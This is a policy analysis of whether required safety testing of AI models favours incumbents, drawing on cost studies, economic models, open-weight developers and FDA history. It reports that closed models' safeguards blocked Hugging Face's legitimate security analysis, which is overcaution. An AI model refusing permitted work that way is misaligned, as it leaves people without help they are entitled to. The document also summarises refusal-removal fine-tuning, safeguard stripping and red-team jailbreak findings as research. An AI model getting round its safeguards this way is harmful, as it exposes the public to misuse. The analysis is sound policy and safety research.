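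The study also has gaps that matter for AI. It covers only existing firms, so it can't count those that regulation stopped from opening. It doesn't separately measure the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up a compliance system, and it leaves out work that firms buy from outsiders. The last gap is small in finance and manufacturing, where outside advisers account for 2.8 and 8.7 per cent of compliance costs in surveys. But a startup with no laboratory would have to buy almost all of a biology trial from outsiders, and a measure based on the startup's own wage bill would miss that cost. Trebbi and colleagues also cite an older study by Hopkins (1995), in which the smallest firms' paperwork and tax costs, relative to turnover, were about twice those of the largest.

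### Compared with the cost of building the model

Critics usually compare the cost of testing with a developer's budget, while defenders of testing prefer to compare it with the cost of the model. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), for example, expresses compliance costs as a percentage of the total investment in each general-purpose model. By this measure, a cost of $7.2 million is 7.2 per cent of a $100 million training run but 72 times the cost of a $100,000 fine-tune.

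The test looks prohibitive for startups and universities when its cost is compared with their budgets, but modest when compared with the cost of a $100 million training run. The startup with $20 million could not have paid for that run anyway. A $100 million run is a realistic example for a law aimed at the most powerful models. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper on how AI could lower the cost of regulation, estimates that 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in several American proposals, corresponded to roughly $100 million of training in 2023.

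The main objection to the economic side of the entrenchment argument is that chips, data and skilled researchers already exclude most would-be entrants, so a test may add very little to the barrier. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) likewise starts from the premise that the scale of AI models concentrates development among a few well-resourced organisations.

A $7.2 million test changes the decision only for developers whose expected profit before testing is between zero and $7.2 million. Those expecting a loss would have stayed out anyway, and those expecting more than $7.2 million would still go ahead. A company that spends $100 million on training probably hopes to earn several hundred million, and its forecast is so uncertain that $7.2 million will rarely change its decision. But if a hundred small companies each spend $100,000 adapting a model, hoping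 to make $1 million, a $7.2 million test stops all of them.

So the objection is convincing for companies training the most expensive models, at least when they can measure the danger being tested. It is weaker for three kinds of developer.

Followers are developers whose models match the leaders' abilities a year or two later. Training costs them less because computing prices have fallen by then. If the cost of a training run falls from $100 million to $10 million and the test still costs $7.2 million, testing rises from 7.2 to 72 per cent of the cost of training. A follower also sells something that customers can already buy elsewhere, so it can't expect the leaders' profit margins.

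AI may also cut the cost of testing. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI systems will do much of the work of running evaluations, attacking models to find flaws and writing the reports that regulators require, except for tasks that need human participants and fixed waiting periods. If that is right, followers would find it harder to test for a biological threshold, which may require a human trial, than for a cyber one.

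A fixed testing cost weighs most heavily on fine-tuners, but only if the law makes them repeat the full test on each adapted model. Teichmann (2026), writing about the EU's law, argues that companies that design and train foundation models should carry the upstream safety duties. That would spare fine-tuners most of the cost. It would not be enough on its own, because further training can add an ability or bring out one that the original developer's tests missed.

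The cost of a test is fixed for each release, so a company that releases a new model every month and tests each one in full pays $86.4 million a year. That is 17 per cent of the medium company's revenue and less than 0.2 per cent of the large company's. The medium company would probably stay in the market but release less often, so its customers would wait longer for improvements.

Waiting also costs money. A startup that spends $20 million a year will spend about $3.1 million in eight weeks, the length of the laboratory sessions in the biology trial, on top of what it pays for testing. A large company loses sales of the new product during that time, but it can cover its expenses with revenue from its existing products.

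### How a company can gain from a rule that costs it money

A large company might not oppose a rule that burdens it if the rule burdens its rivals more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why, using a model in which one dominant firm sets the price and many small firms follow it. Each small firm sells more until the cost of one more unit equals the price. The dominant firm's residual demand is what remains after the small firms have sold all they want to at that price.

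Suppose a rule raises the small firms' cost of producing each extra unit. They sell less, which leaves more customers for the dominant firm, so it can charge a higher price for the same output. It gains if that price increase is larger than the increase in its own average cost. From their equations, the price increase at the dominant firm's original output is

Δ*p* = Δ*m* / (1 + *e* / ((1 − *s*)*f*)),

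where Δ*m* is the increase in the small firms' cost per extra unit, *e* is how strongly customers respond to price, *f* is how strongly the small firms' output responds to price, and *s* is the dominant firm's market share. Take a share of 60 per cent, with *e* at 0.5 and *f* at 1. If the rule adds $9 to what it costs rivals to serve each extra subscriber, the dominant firm can charge $4 more. It comes out ahead as long as the rule adds less than $4 per subscriber to its own costs.

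The gain is immediate and doesn't require rivals to leave the market, whereas a company that tries to ruin its rivals by cutting prices has to lose money first. In a later paper, *Cost-Raising Strategies*, Salop and Scheffman (1987) added that the company doesn't need market power in the classical sense. But if customers can switch freely to something the rule doesn't cover, such as an exempt open-weight model, the dominant firm can't raise its price and the rule only adds to its costs.

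The cost of testing does not fit this model perfectly, because it doesn't change the cost of serving one more customer. A small developer that pays for testing and stays in business has no new reason to cut its output. A fixed cost mainly helps an incumbent by keeping rivals out. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, note that a potential entrant decides whether to enter based on its average cost, which here includes testing.

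Hviid and Olczak found that a firm can profit from a rise in fixed costs, even if its own costs rise as much as its rivals' or more, provided that the rise excludes a rival and the firm itself stays in the market. In an invented example based on one of the standard models they use, two identical companies choose how much to sell. Before testing costs, each earns $16 million, but would earn $36 million if it had the market to itself.

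| Cost of the test to each company | Companies left | Incumbent's profit after testing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Two | $16 million |
| $7.2 million | Two | $8.8 million |
| $17 million | One | $19 million |
| $21 million | One | $15 million |

If the test costs $7.2 million, both companies stay in the market and the incumbent earns less. At $17 million, the rival can't cover the cost, and the incumbent earns more than it did without the rule. At $21 million, the test costs the incumbent more than it gains from having no rival. The incumbent can profit from a less expensive test, starting at about $9 million in this market, if the rival expects the incumbent to keep selling as much as a monopolist would. An incumbent therefore gains from testing only when the test costs a lot compared with what a rival could earn. This is another reason to doubt that a cheap screening test would protect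 incumbents from competition.

Hviid and Olczak show that a firm with somewhat higher running costs can exclude a more efficient rival in this way, which leaves customers with less choice and a worse supplier.

Salop and colleagues also considered which rivals an incumbent would most like to burden. Established rivals have already spent money they can't get back, so they will fight hard against a rule that threatens their business. Firms that haven't entered yet have less to lose and will spend less on opposing it, so the paper calls excluding them a "better buy" for the incumbent. But Salop and colleagues are careful about motive, since the same regulation can raise some producers' profits and also make consumers better off. Their theory can still be used to rule out some accusations, because a wish to raise rivals' costs is a poor explanation for a testing rule that is too cheap or too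 easy to avoid to raise them.

### What a certificate is worth to an unknown company

Testing can also help a newcomer. Buyers can't easily judge whether an unknown company's model is safe, so some will choose a familiar name. A trusted certificate would therefore be worth more to a startup than to an incumbent, which already has a reputation. Suppose a startup expects a profit of $5 million without a certificate and $15 million with one, before paying for the test. If the test costs $7.2 million, the startup still keeps $7.8 million and is better off for having taken it.

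But a startup in that position would pay for the test without any law. A legal requirement helps it only if voluntary certificates don't convince buyers, perhaps because developers can shop around for a lenient tester. The required certificate also has to be credible. In Burnat and Davidson's model, customers buy only from a vendor open enough to inspection to meet a procurement or certification standard, and the vendor is only as open as the standard requires. If the vendor controls much of the evidence and its customers would find it hard to switch, it does less to prevent harm than would be best for society.

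In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the chance of harm is 37 per cent when switching is difficult and there are no independent audits. It falls to 27 per cent when switching becomes easier, and to zero when strong independent audits are added. They chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism, so these figures are not estimates for real products. The model also has only one vendor, so it can't show whether certificates help newcomers compete. But it gives buyers a good reason to discount a certificate based on the vendor's own evidence, and independent evidence costs more.

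Most customers may not want proof that a model is below the threshold. A law firm buying a drafting tool wants to know whether it invents cases. A test showing that the model can't help make a virus doesn't measure that, and the victims of such a virus would mostly be strangers to the firm. Governments, insurers and the cloud companies that host models have more reason to care, so a startup that sells to them has the best chance of earning back some of what it spends on the test.

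## Startups, universities and open-weight developers

Premise 3 is that small developers cannot afford the proof they are required to give. How true this is depends mostly on what they release. A startup that rents a model from OpenAI releases no model of its own. A university may publish a model so that other researchers can study it. A company that publishes its model's weights has to consider what strangers will do with them, which is much harder to test.

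### Startups that train, adapt or rent models

Very few startups train large models from scratch. VentureBeat called the open models of Arcee AI, an American company of 30 people, a rare attempt by a US startup to do so. Arcee trained an open-weight model called Trinity Large for about $20 million. VentureBeat later reported that the company had just under $50 million in total capital, so it was risking the whole business on the run. Training took 33 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips, according to The Decoder.

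Critics need an example of a developer that can afford to build a capable model but not to test it, and Arcee comes close. After paying for the training run, it had less than $30 million for everything else. A biology trial like Active Site's, which cost $1.9 million, would have taken at least 6 per cent of that, a serious expense but one the company could have survived. Finding people to run the trial would have been harder than paying for it, and the eight weeks of laboratory sessions would have lasted longer than the model's training.

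Whether Arcee would have to prove anything depends on how lawmakers define the models a law covers. Several American proposals set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Trinity Large uses about 13 billion parameters for each token it processes, and training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. The model would therefore have needed more than a thousand trillion tokens to reach that threshold, far more text than anyone trains on, so a rule based on computing power would not affect Arcee. A rule based on capability would require at least a screening test. A regulator would have some reason to want one, because Arcee built a later version of the model to compete with Anthropic's Claude Opus on agent tasks.

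More startups may end up in this position. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) expects an expensive capability to cost about a tenth as much within roughly a year. At that rate, a model that costs $200 million to train now would cost $20 million in a year, the amount Arcee paid. Like Ng, Ball warns that a threshold set at today's frontier will eventually apply to smaller firms.

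Such a startup could not buy everything it needs. Testers keep some tests for dangerous capabilities private, because the questions can be sensitive and a model trained on the answers would score too well. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a study of a leading Chinese open-weight model by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used private sets of harmful cyber requests and sensitive biology questions. A startup without access to such sets would have to write its own, which takes specialists who can recognise a dangerous answer. It would also have to persuade its investors to wait while those specialists worked.

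Far more startups adapt somebody else's model. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* counts 151,448 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face derived from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of open-weight models. Requiring a single $3,000 cyber task for each one would cost their makers about $450 million in total. Nobody would pay that, so a workable rule has to exempt most adaptations. The difficult cases are companies that add ability in a dangerous field, such as a biotechnology startup that trains a strong open model on its own laboratory records. It may employ excellent biologists but nobody who knows how to test a model for misuse.

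Startups that build on a rented model usually wouldn't have to prove anything, because the supplier releases the model and carries the burden. They could still lose if the rule left them with fewer or more expensive suppliers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that, on cyber tasks both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task at advertised prices and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In a similar comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A startup that relies on the cheaper models would have good reason to oppose a rule that kept their successors off the market.

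### Universities

Universities rarely train models near the frontier. In a 2023 study cited in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that industry's models in 2021 had 29 times as many parameters as academic ones. That figure is old, but companies also made nearly all the models in a table of leading models kept by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Exceptions include GLM-4.6, which Epoch AI credits jointly to the Chinese company Z.ai and Tsinghua University in Beijing.

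A law aimed at the most capable models would therefore seldom affect universities that train their own models. Even a cheap screening test could be a nuisance, since it might cost more than training an academic model. But a screening rule with a sensible lower limit would exempt most of these models.

The burden is more likely to fall on researchers who modify strong models that others have published. AISI points out that some safety research needs access to the weights. To find out whether a safeguard survives retraining, for example, researchers have to retrain a capable model and try to break the safeguard. If the law treats every modified model as a new one, they may have to prove that their version is below the threshold before sharing it. Cheap screening doesn't help them, because the starting model is already strong. A group that spent a few thousand dollars on retraining could face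 the same questions as the company that spent millions on the original.

Universities also test other people's models. They carry no burden of proof when they do, because they aren't releasing the models, but they still have to pay for good evidence. The EvalEval article reports that academic groups are now limited by money more than by technical ability. Comparing six models on PaperBench, with three runs each, costs more than $150,000. OpenAI made a version that skips running the code and costs about half as much per attempt, because many groups couldn't afford the full benchmark. If a law demands more evidence from developers without paying anyone to check it, companies could become the only ones able to dispute one another's results.

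A research exemption could deal with much of this. It might cover training, modifying and testing a model inside a university, where few people can use it and the university can stop the project. Its weak point is publication of the weights, because once a strong model is public, its makers' purpose doesn't limit who uses it or for what. An exemption that covered publication would also be easy to exploit, since a company could pay a university laboratory to release a model and then sell services based on it. It can also be difficult to tell which institution made a model. CAISI notes that researchers from Tsinghua founded Z.ai, which later shared the credit for GLM-4.6 with the university.

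A narrower exemption would let researchers share a risky model with named colleagues under an agreement, and would require the ordinary proof only before they published it. However, outsiders couldn't freely repeat the work, and researchers at less well-known institutions might struggle to get access. The exemption may also raise a constitutional question in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing regime for them should include First Amendment protections anyway.

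### Why published weights are harder to clear

A company that keeps its model's weights private can watch how people use the model, ban customers, improve its filters and withdraw the model. AISI explains that a company that publishes the weights permanently loses all these options. Anyone can then copy the model, run it on a private computer and remove its safeguards. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests still works against people who don't try to undo it, but Ball notes that removing safeguards often takes very little computing power.

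Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, observes that safety proposals often assume that one company makes a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens afterwards. He credits open-source developers with persuading California's legislators to correct some of the mismatches between such proposals and open-source development without giving up their safety goals. But taking part in legislation requires technical and legal expertise, and Slater thinks many open-source developers lack the capacity to do it.

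In a capability test, the developer of an open-weight model has to examine the most dangerous version a capable adversary could make, as well as the version it releases. This requires assumptions about the adversary's skill, money and data. Those assumptions have to hold for years, because a model published today will still be available when retraining is cheaper and methods are better. Testing a closed model involves some of the same guesswork, but if the guess is wrong, the company can add a safeguard or shut the model down.

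Open-weight developers also have fewer ways to qualify for release, because they can't credibly rely on safeguards when their tests fail to rule out a harmful ability. If the model has the ability, better testing will only confirm it. Requiring proof of safety therefore limits how capable a published open-weight model may be, however rich its developer is. This limit is separate from the fixed cost of testing, and no subsidy would remove it.

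### OpenAI's worst-case study

The most detailed public attempt at this kind of test came from OpenAI, before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger of the two models as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, to see whether an adversary could bring it to the level OpenAI classes as High in its safety policy. In biology, a model at that level gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

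The imagined adversary had technical expertise, good training software and perhaps several million dollars' worth of computing time, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero with little loss of ability. They then trained it further in biology, where it could use a web browser, and in cybersecurity, where it could run commands on a computer. They compared the results with several Chinese open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High.

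The retraining helped considerably in biology, but the altered model still scored worse than o3 on three of OpenAI's four tests and beat it by one point on the other. On a set of tests by SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

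The cyber training made little difference. The model improved slightly on professional-level challenges, but by too little to rule out chance, and it stayed below o3. None of the models the researchers tried succeeded in simulated computer networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most failures to general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach. They also estimated that an adversary who kept retrying would need 367 attempts per challenge for the model to solve three quarters of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker who wanted to stay unnoticed on a live system.

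OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded the model had not reached High in either field. OpenAI then published the weights.

The study is good evidence but not strict proof. Its main argument is that OpenAI had rated o3 below High, and the worst-case version of gpt-oss was on the whole no more capable than o3. That argument fails if OpenAI misjudged o3 or if the tests don't predict real danger, and most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for the steps that matter. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may have underestimated the model, including small training sets and fairly simple tools. OpenAI was also judging its own product, with no regulator to satisfy.

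Wallace and colleagues also asked how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already download. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as the version OpenAI planned to release. This is a reasonable argument for releasing one model, but it doesn't show that the model is below the threshold, and it can fail when developers use it repeatedly. Suppose the threshold is 20 points above the best open model, and each new release scores 3 points higher than the last. Every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, yet the seventh release crosses the threshold. Wallace and colleagues warn of this kind of gradual drift and recommend also assessing absolute risk.

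### Whether a small developer could repeat it

Wallace and colleagues do not give the cost of their study. If a small developer spent as much on computing as their imagined adversary, it would spend between $1 million and $10 million. That is between 2 and 20 per cent of Arcee's capital, and a company with that much capital could afford the lower amount.

OpenAI had other advantages that would be harder to match. It used its own reasoning-model training software, which its model card describes as leading the field, and unpublished biology data, some of it made with the specialist firm Gryphon Scientific. Experts with doctorates wrote out laboratory procedures they had used themselves that were not available online, and 12 independent experts answered questions based on these procedures to provide a human comparison. OpenAI could also run a version of o3 that did not refuse dangerous questions.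 A startup normally cannot get such a version of a competitor's model, so it would need another reference model already shown to be below the threshold.

A cheaper version of OpenAI's retraining test might reveal much of a model's danger. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a web browser. Hobbyists already remove refusals from popular open-weight models, and a competent startup could do both. But OpenAI learned that these two steps accounted for most of its model's danger only by trying the more expensive training as well, and the same may not be true of another model. When a startup's retraining produces little improvement, the regulator can't easily tell whether the model can't be improved much or the startup retrained it badly. The regulator must then either refuse the release or risk approving a dangerous model.

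The comparison with o3 will also become less useful as models improve. It worked in 2025 because o3 was a strong model that OpenAI considered safely below the High threshold. If the comparison model is itself above the threshold, being weaker than it does not show that a new model is below. Wallace and colleagues expect that, if progress continues, even small open-weight models may reach High.

### How far open models trail closed ones

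How far open-weight models trail closed ones gives a rough idea of when their developers will face these difficulties. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

AISI's July 2026 estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones covers only cyber abilities. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks and on attacks against simulated networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The two open models did about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a lag of 6 to 10 months that AISI measured in 2025. AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' abilities, so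 it may have slightly underestimated them.

Later results give less support to the idea that open models are steadily catching up. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, puts their lag in cyber capabilities at 6 to 7 months in October 2026, based on the newer GLM-5.3. AISI and CAISI also tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks, The Decoder reported.

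| Estimate | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026, GLM-5.2 only | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026, GLM-5.2 only | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

These numbers come from different tests, so the table doesn't establish a trend. A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability if closed models have just improved sharply. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps it has recorded, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

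Still, a lag of roughly half a year is short compared with the time it takes to organise a serious human trial. When the best closed models reach a threshold, open-weight developers can expect to approach it soon afterwards, and a screening test will then no longer be enough to clear them. An eight-week wait for results would also stretch a four-month lag to nearly six months if it applied only to open-weight developers, though the lag would stay about the same if closed developers had to wait equally long.

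### A burden on cheap rivals, or on real risk

Critics can reasonably say that a heavier testing burden for open-weight models would fall on the incumbents' most important low-price rivals. The Manhattan Institute explains that any company with servers can offer an open-weight model to customers, and competition among these hosts pushes the price toward the cost of computing. The models are also becoming useful for more valuable work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow quickly. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* says that leaders of closed-model companies criticise their more open competitors as inherently risky.

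In Salop and Scheffman's model, a dominant firm cannot raise its price if customers can freely switch to a product that the rule doesn't cover. A rule that blocked new open-weight models would gradually remove that option. Customers could keep the models they had already downloaded, so the incumbents would gain little at first, but more as those models became outdated.

There is also strong evidence that open-weight models carry more risk than closed ones. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused in ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on software. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model refused none of the offensive cyber or sensitive biology tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish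 the cyber test on it. Closed models also have serious weaknesses. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of ways past the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But those companies can fix a weakness once they know about it, which nobody can do for every copy of a published model.

Refusals by AI models can also hinder legitimate security work. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, safeguards on the leading closed models blocked the company's requests for help analysing the attack. According to the Manhattan Institute, Hugging Face's staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own servers. A fair test of whether a model is safe to publish would also have to count such benefits.

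The same testing rule can protect both the public and incumbents. Worst-case testing is easy to justify for a model near the threshold, because publication removes the remedies that would otherwise limit the harm from a mistake. It is much harder to justify for a model that a cheap test has shown to be weak, since retraining is unlikely to make it a serious threat. A law that required a full study like OpenAI's before anyone could publish a weak model would protect incumbents far more than the public. If anything, current American practice favors open models. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary review of frontier models for cyber risk has so far not covered them.

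### Large and foreign open-weight developers

Many open-weight developers are large companies, though they are treated as small outsiders in much of the entrenchment argument. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba have all published weights. Slater discusses a letter in favour of open weights that more than 250 organisations, including Nvidia and Microsoft, signed in the summer of 2026. These five companies could all afford a worst-case study, though the limit on publishing dangerous models would still apply to them.

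Z.ai is harder to classify. CAISI reports that Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, but by July 2026 its market value was about $65 billion. A company with that valuation can raise a great deal of money, so comparing its testing bill with its revenue alone would make it look much less able to pay for testing than it is.

Z.ai is also Chinese, like many of the leading open-weight developers. The Manhattan Institute cites Hugging Face figures showing that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of open-weight downloads on the platform between February 2025 and February 2026, against 36.5 per cent for American ones. It adds that low prices and easy adaptation are drawing more American startups to Chinese models, and that some of the biggest open-weight releases by American developers in 2026 started from Chinese models.

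If the United States required proof of safety before publication but enforced the rule only against developers within its reach, Arcee would have to pay for tests. Z.ai could still publish a similar model from Beijing, and Americans could download it the same day. CAISI found that Z.ai had reported no results of its own for cyber abilities or safeguards, and The Next Web found no published safety framework for GLM-5.2. The rule would put Arcee at a disadvantage and do little to reduce the danger, at least where the foreign model was equally capable. It would accomplish more if the best American open model were well ahead of the Chinese ones, because blocking it would delay public access to a new ability.

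A government could try to cover foreign models by regulating the American companies that host them. That would give Chinese developers a commercial reason to seek approval, though it wouldn't stop people from running the weights on their own machines. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still be useful after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. Governments can at least test a foreign open model without its developer's help. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran them on its own servers, though by then anyone else could download them too.

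The Manhattan Institute proposes to increase the supply of American open models instead. The leading companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats, including the theft and copying of their models. Under the proposal, a company that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Startups that build on open models would gain a steady supply, and the companies publishing them could afford the tests.

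Arcee might be worse off, since it would have to compete with free models from the industry's richest companies. The proposal would also make the supply of American open models depend more on those companies, so it could lower prices for users without helping new developers enter the market. The Manhattan Institute acknowledges that only a narrow range of models would be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the companies' intellectual property. Without safeguards that survive retraining, that range would keep shrinking as Chinese models improve, because the minimum ability needed to compete with them would rise toward a fixed danger threshold.

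## What testing and compliance rules did to competition in other industries

Premise 4 is that the cost of proof makes small developers leave the field, stay small or release late, and that this harms competition. Arithmetic can show which developers would struggle to pay for a test, but not how a law would change the market. American regulators have required tests of new medicines and many medical devices for decades, so researchers can measure what happened in those industries.

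Studies of how a rule affected competition need a comparison, because companies that never started leave no records and an industry can lose small firms for reasons unrelated to regulation. The most useful studies compare companies under a rule with companies in another country, or look at a rule that changed for some products but not others.

### Small drug companies after 1962

In 1962, Congress began requiring drug companies to show that a new medicine was effective as well as safe before selling it. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) estimated how FDA rules affected companies of different sizes, measured by research spending. It used British productivity trends to isolate the effect of the American rules.

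Smaller American companies suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity", while the decline at the largest companies was moderate. The largest companies apparently gained overall, because the extra sales from having fewer competitors outweighed their research losses. Hviid and Olczak's theory predicts such a gain for an incumbent that survives a costly rule when its rivals do not. The gain is stronger evidence of entrenchment than a fall in small companies' research alone.

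The main doubt is that the British comparison would not account for some other change that happened only in the United States and hurt small companies most. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, had earlier described "considerable controversy" about why American drug innovation was declining, and listed five hypotheses. The comparison would account for a worldwide shortage of easy discoveries, because British companies should have had the same trouble.

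Thomas also measured research productivity rather than closures. A small company whose research stops yielding new products can survive for years on its old ones, so his result is better evidence that small firms stay small than that they leave the market.

### Why a neutral regulator might favor companies it knows

Large companies could also gain from the way a regulator makes its decisions. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) models an industry in which every company has the same political influence and makes products of the same quality. In the model, larger and older companies still get faster approvals.

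In the model, the regulator watches a series of trials and learns how dangerous a product is. The harm it has seen by time *t* is

*X*(*t*) = *μt* + *σz*(*t*),

where *μ* is the product's true rate of harm, *σ* is how noisy the trials are, and *z*(*t*) is a random term with mean zero and variance *t*. The average harm observed per month, *X*(*t*)/*t*, therefore has a variance of *σ*²/*t* around the true rate. Waiting makes the estimate more precise, but each extra month helps less than the one before. Since an approval is hard to take back, the regulator waits until the benefit of approving exceeds both the likely damage to its reputation and the value of learning more.

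A simplified version shows why familiarity helps. Suppose the regulator approves a product once its uncertainty about the danger, measured as a variance, has fallen to *w*. If it starts with uncertainty *v*, it has to wait

*t* = *σ*²(1/*w* − 1/*v*).

Suppose a regulator approves a product once the variance of its estimate of the product's safety falls to 1 (*w*), and each month of evidence has a noise variance of 12 (*σ*²). For an unknown company, the estimate starts with a variance (*v*) of 4, and approval takes nine months. For a company whose earlier products the regulator has already studied, *v* starts at 2, and approval takes six months. The waits differ even if the two products are equally safe, and neither company has lobbied anyone. In Carpenter's full model, a company that submits more applications can expect quicker approval even if its safety record is worse than average.

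Carpenter adds that larger companies often reach a new market first, when patients are pressing for a treatment, and that a delay costs them less relative to their assets. His point about method is just as important for the AI debate. Faster approvals for large companies can't alone show that an agency is captured, because one would also expect them from an honest agency that learns from experience.

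### Later drugs wait longer

Carpenter, Zucker and colleagues (2010), in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, tested part of this theory on 1,080 new drugs submitted to the FDA between 1950 and 2006 and later approved. Early-entrant protection means the first products in a market niche, which for drugs is a disease, get more favorable treatment from the regulator than later ones.

The later a drug came in the order of entry, the longer its approval took. A one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of that order was associated with 3.6 more months of expected approval time. On a logarithmic scale, moving from first to second counts as much as moving from fifth to tenth. A startup that spends $20 million a year would spend $6 million in 3.6 months.

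The pattern depended heavily on the disease, not on which company applied. Carpenter, Zucker and colleagues take this as evidence against capture and in favor of what they call consumer co-optation, in which the regulator responds to organised patients. Once a disease has one treatment, there is less pressure to hurry the next. The gap between early and late drugs seems to have widened after the 1962 law, but a 1992 law that made companies pay fees for reviews did not change it.

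A very large company can be third to treat a disease, so order of entry doesn't measure company size. The study also covers only drugs that the FDA eventually approved. If companies abandoned some later entrants during long reviews, 3.6 months understates the disadvantage. An agency with limited staff has a good reason to review the first treatment for a disease before the fifth, so some of the delay may be sensible.

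The same thing would happen with AI only if users pressed a regulator to allow the release of the first model with a particular ability, then lost interest in later ones. That could happen with a specialised medical model, but it seems less likely with a general chatbot, whose users want every improvement.

Evidence that the FDA favors companies simply because they are familiar is weaker. Olson's analysis of drugs approved from 1990 to 1992, described in Carpenter's 2004 paper, found shorter approval times for companies with more employees, more research spending and more applications. But *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of this research, calls the findings mixed. Olson's later work found that the effect shrank after the 1992 fee law, and several studies by Carpenter and his colleagues found that a company's characteristics had little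 or no influence. By contrast, a study of 884 drug applications, quoted in the blog post *FDA Serves Status*, found that companies in the top 15 per cent for scientific standing waited roughly 200 days less than a company of median standing.

The fee law may have mattered because it paid for more reviewers, who could then rely less on a company's reputation. If so, an AI regulator with plenty of expert staff would be fairer to newcomers than an overstretched one.

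A regulator can also make different mistakes about small and large companies. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, model a company that knows more about its product than the regulator does and can run public experiments before applying. When the experiments are short, most of the good products that the regulator wrongly rejects come from small companies, for which experiments cost more. When the experiments are long, the result reverses. AI companies usually plan only days or weeks for testing before a release. That looks more like the short case, but the theory is too abstract to settle the question.

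### The first device of its kind waits longest

Medical devices show the opposite pattern from drugs. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first device of a new kind spent 34 per cent (7.2 months) longer in FDA review than the devices that followed it. That implies review times of about 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower. Stern roughly estimates the cost of such a delay to be at least 7 per cent of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

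Stern found that approval times were largely unrelated to how novel a device was, but fell considerably when the FDA published objective guidelines. *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, from Smith School of Business, reports that after the FDA issued guidance on nine devices, later entrants' approval times fell by about 40 per cent, or 6.1 months. The delay seems to come largely from companies and officials not yet knowing what evidence the agency wants.

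According to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, Stern contrasts this with drugs, which she describes as a relatively homogeneous group of products with decades of regulation behind them. Even the first drug for a disease is evaluated through clinical trials, which are a familiar kind of evidence.

Small companies were less likely to be pioneers in new device markets. Stern calls this consistent with higher relative costs for companies that are short of money. But small companies might also avoid new markets because they lack a sales force or can't afford to teach surgeons a new technique. The finding doesn't show how many would have been pioneers under a quicker process.

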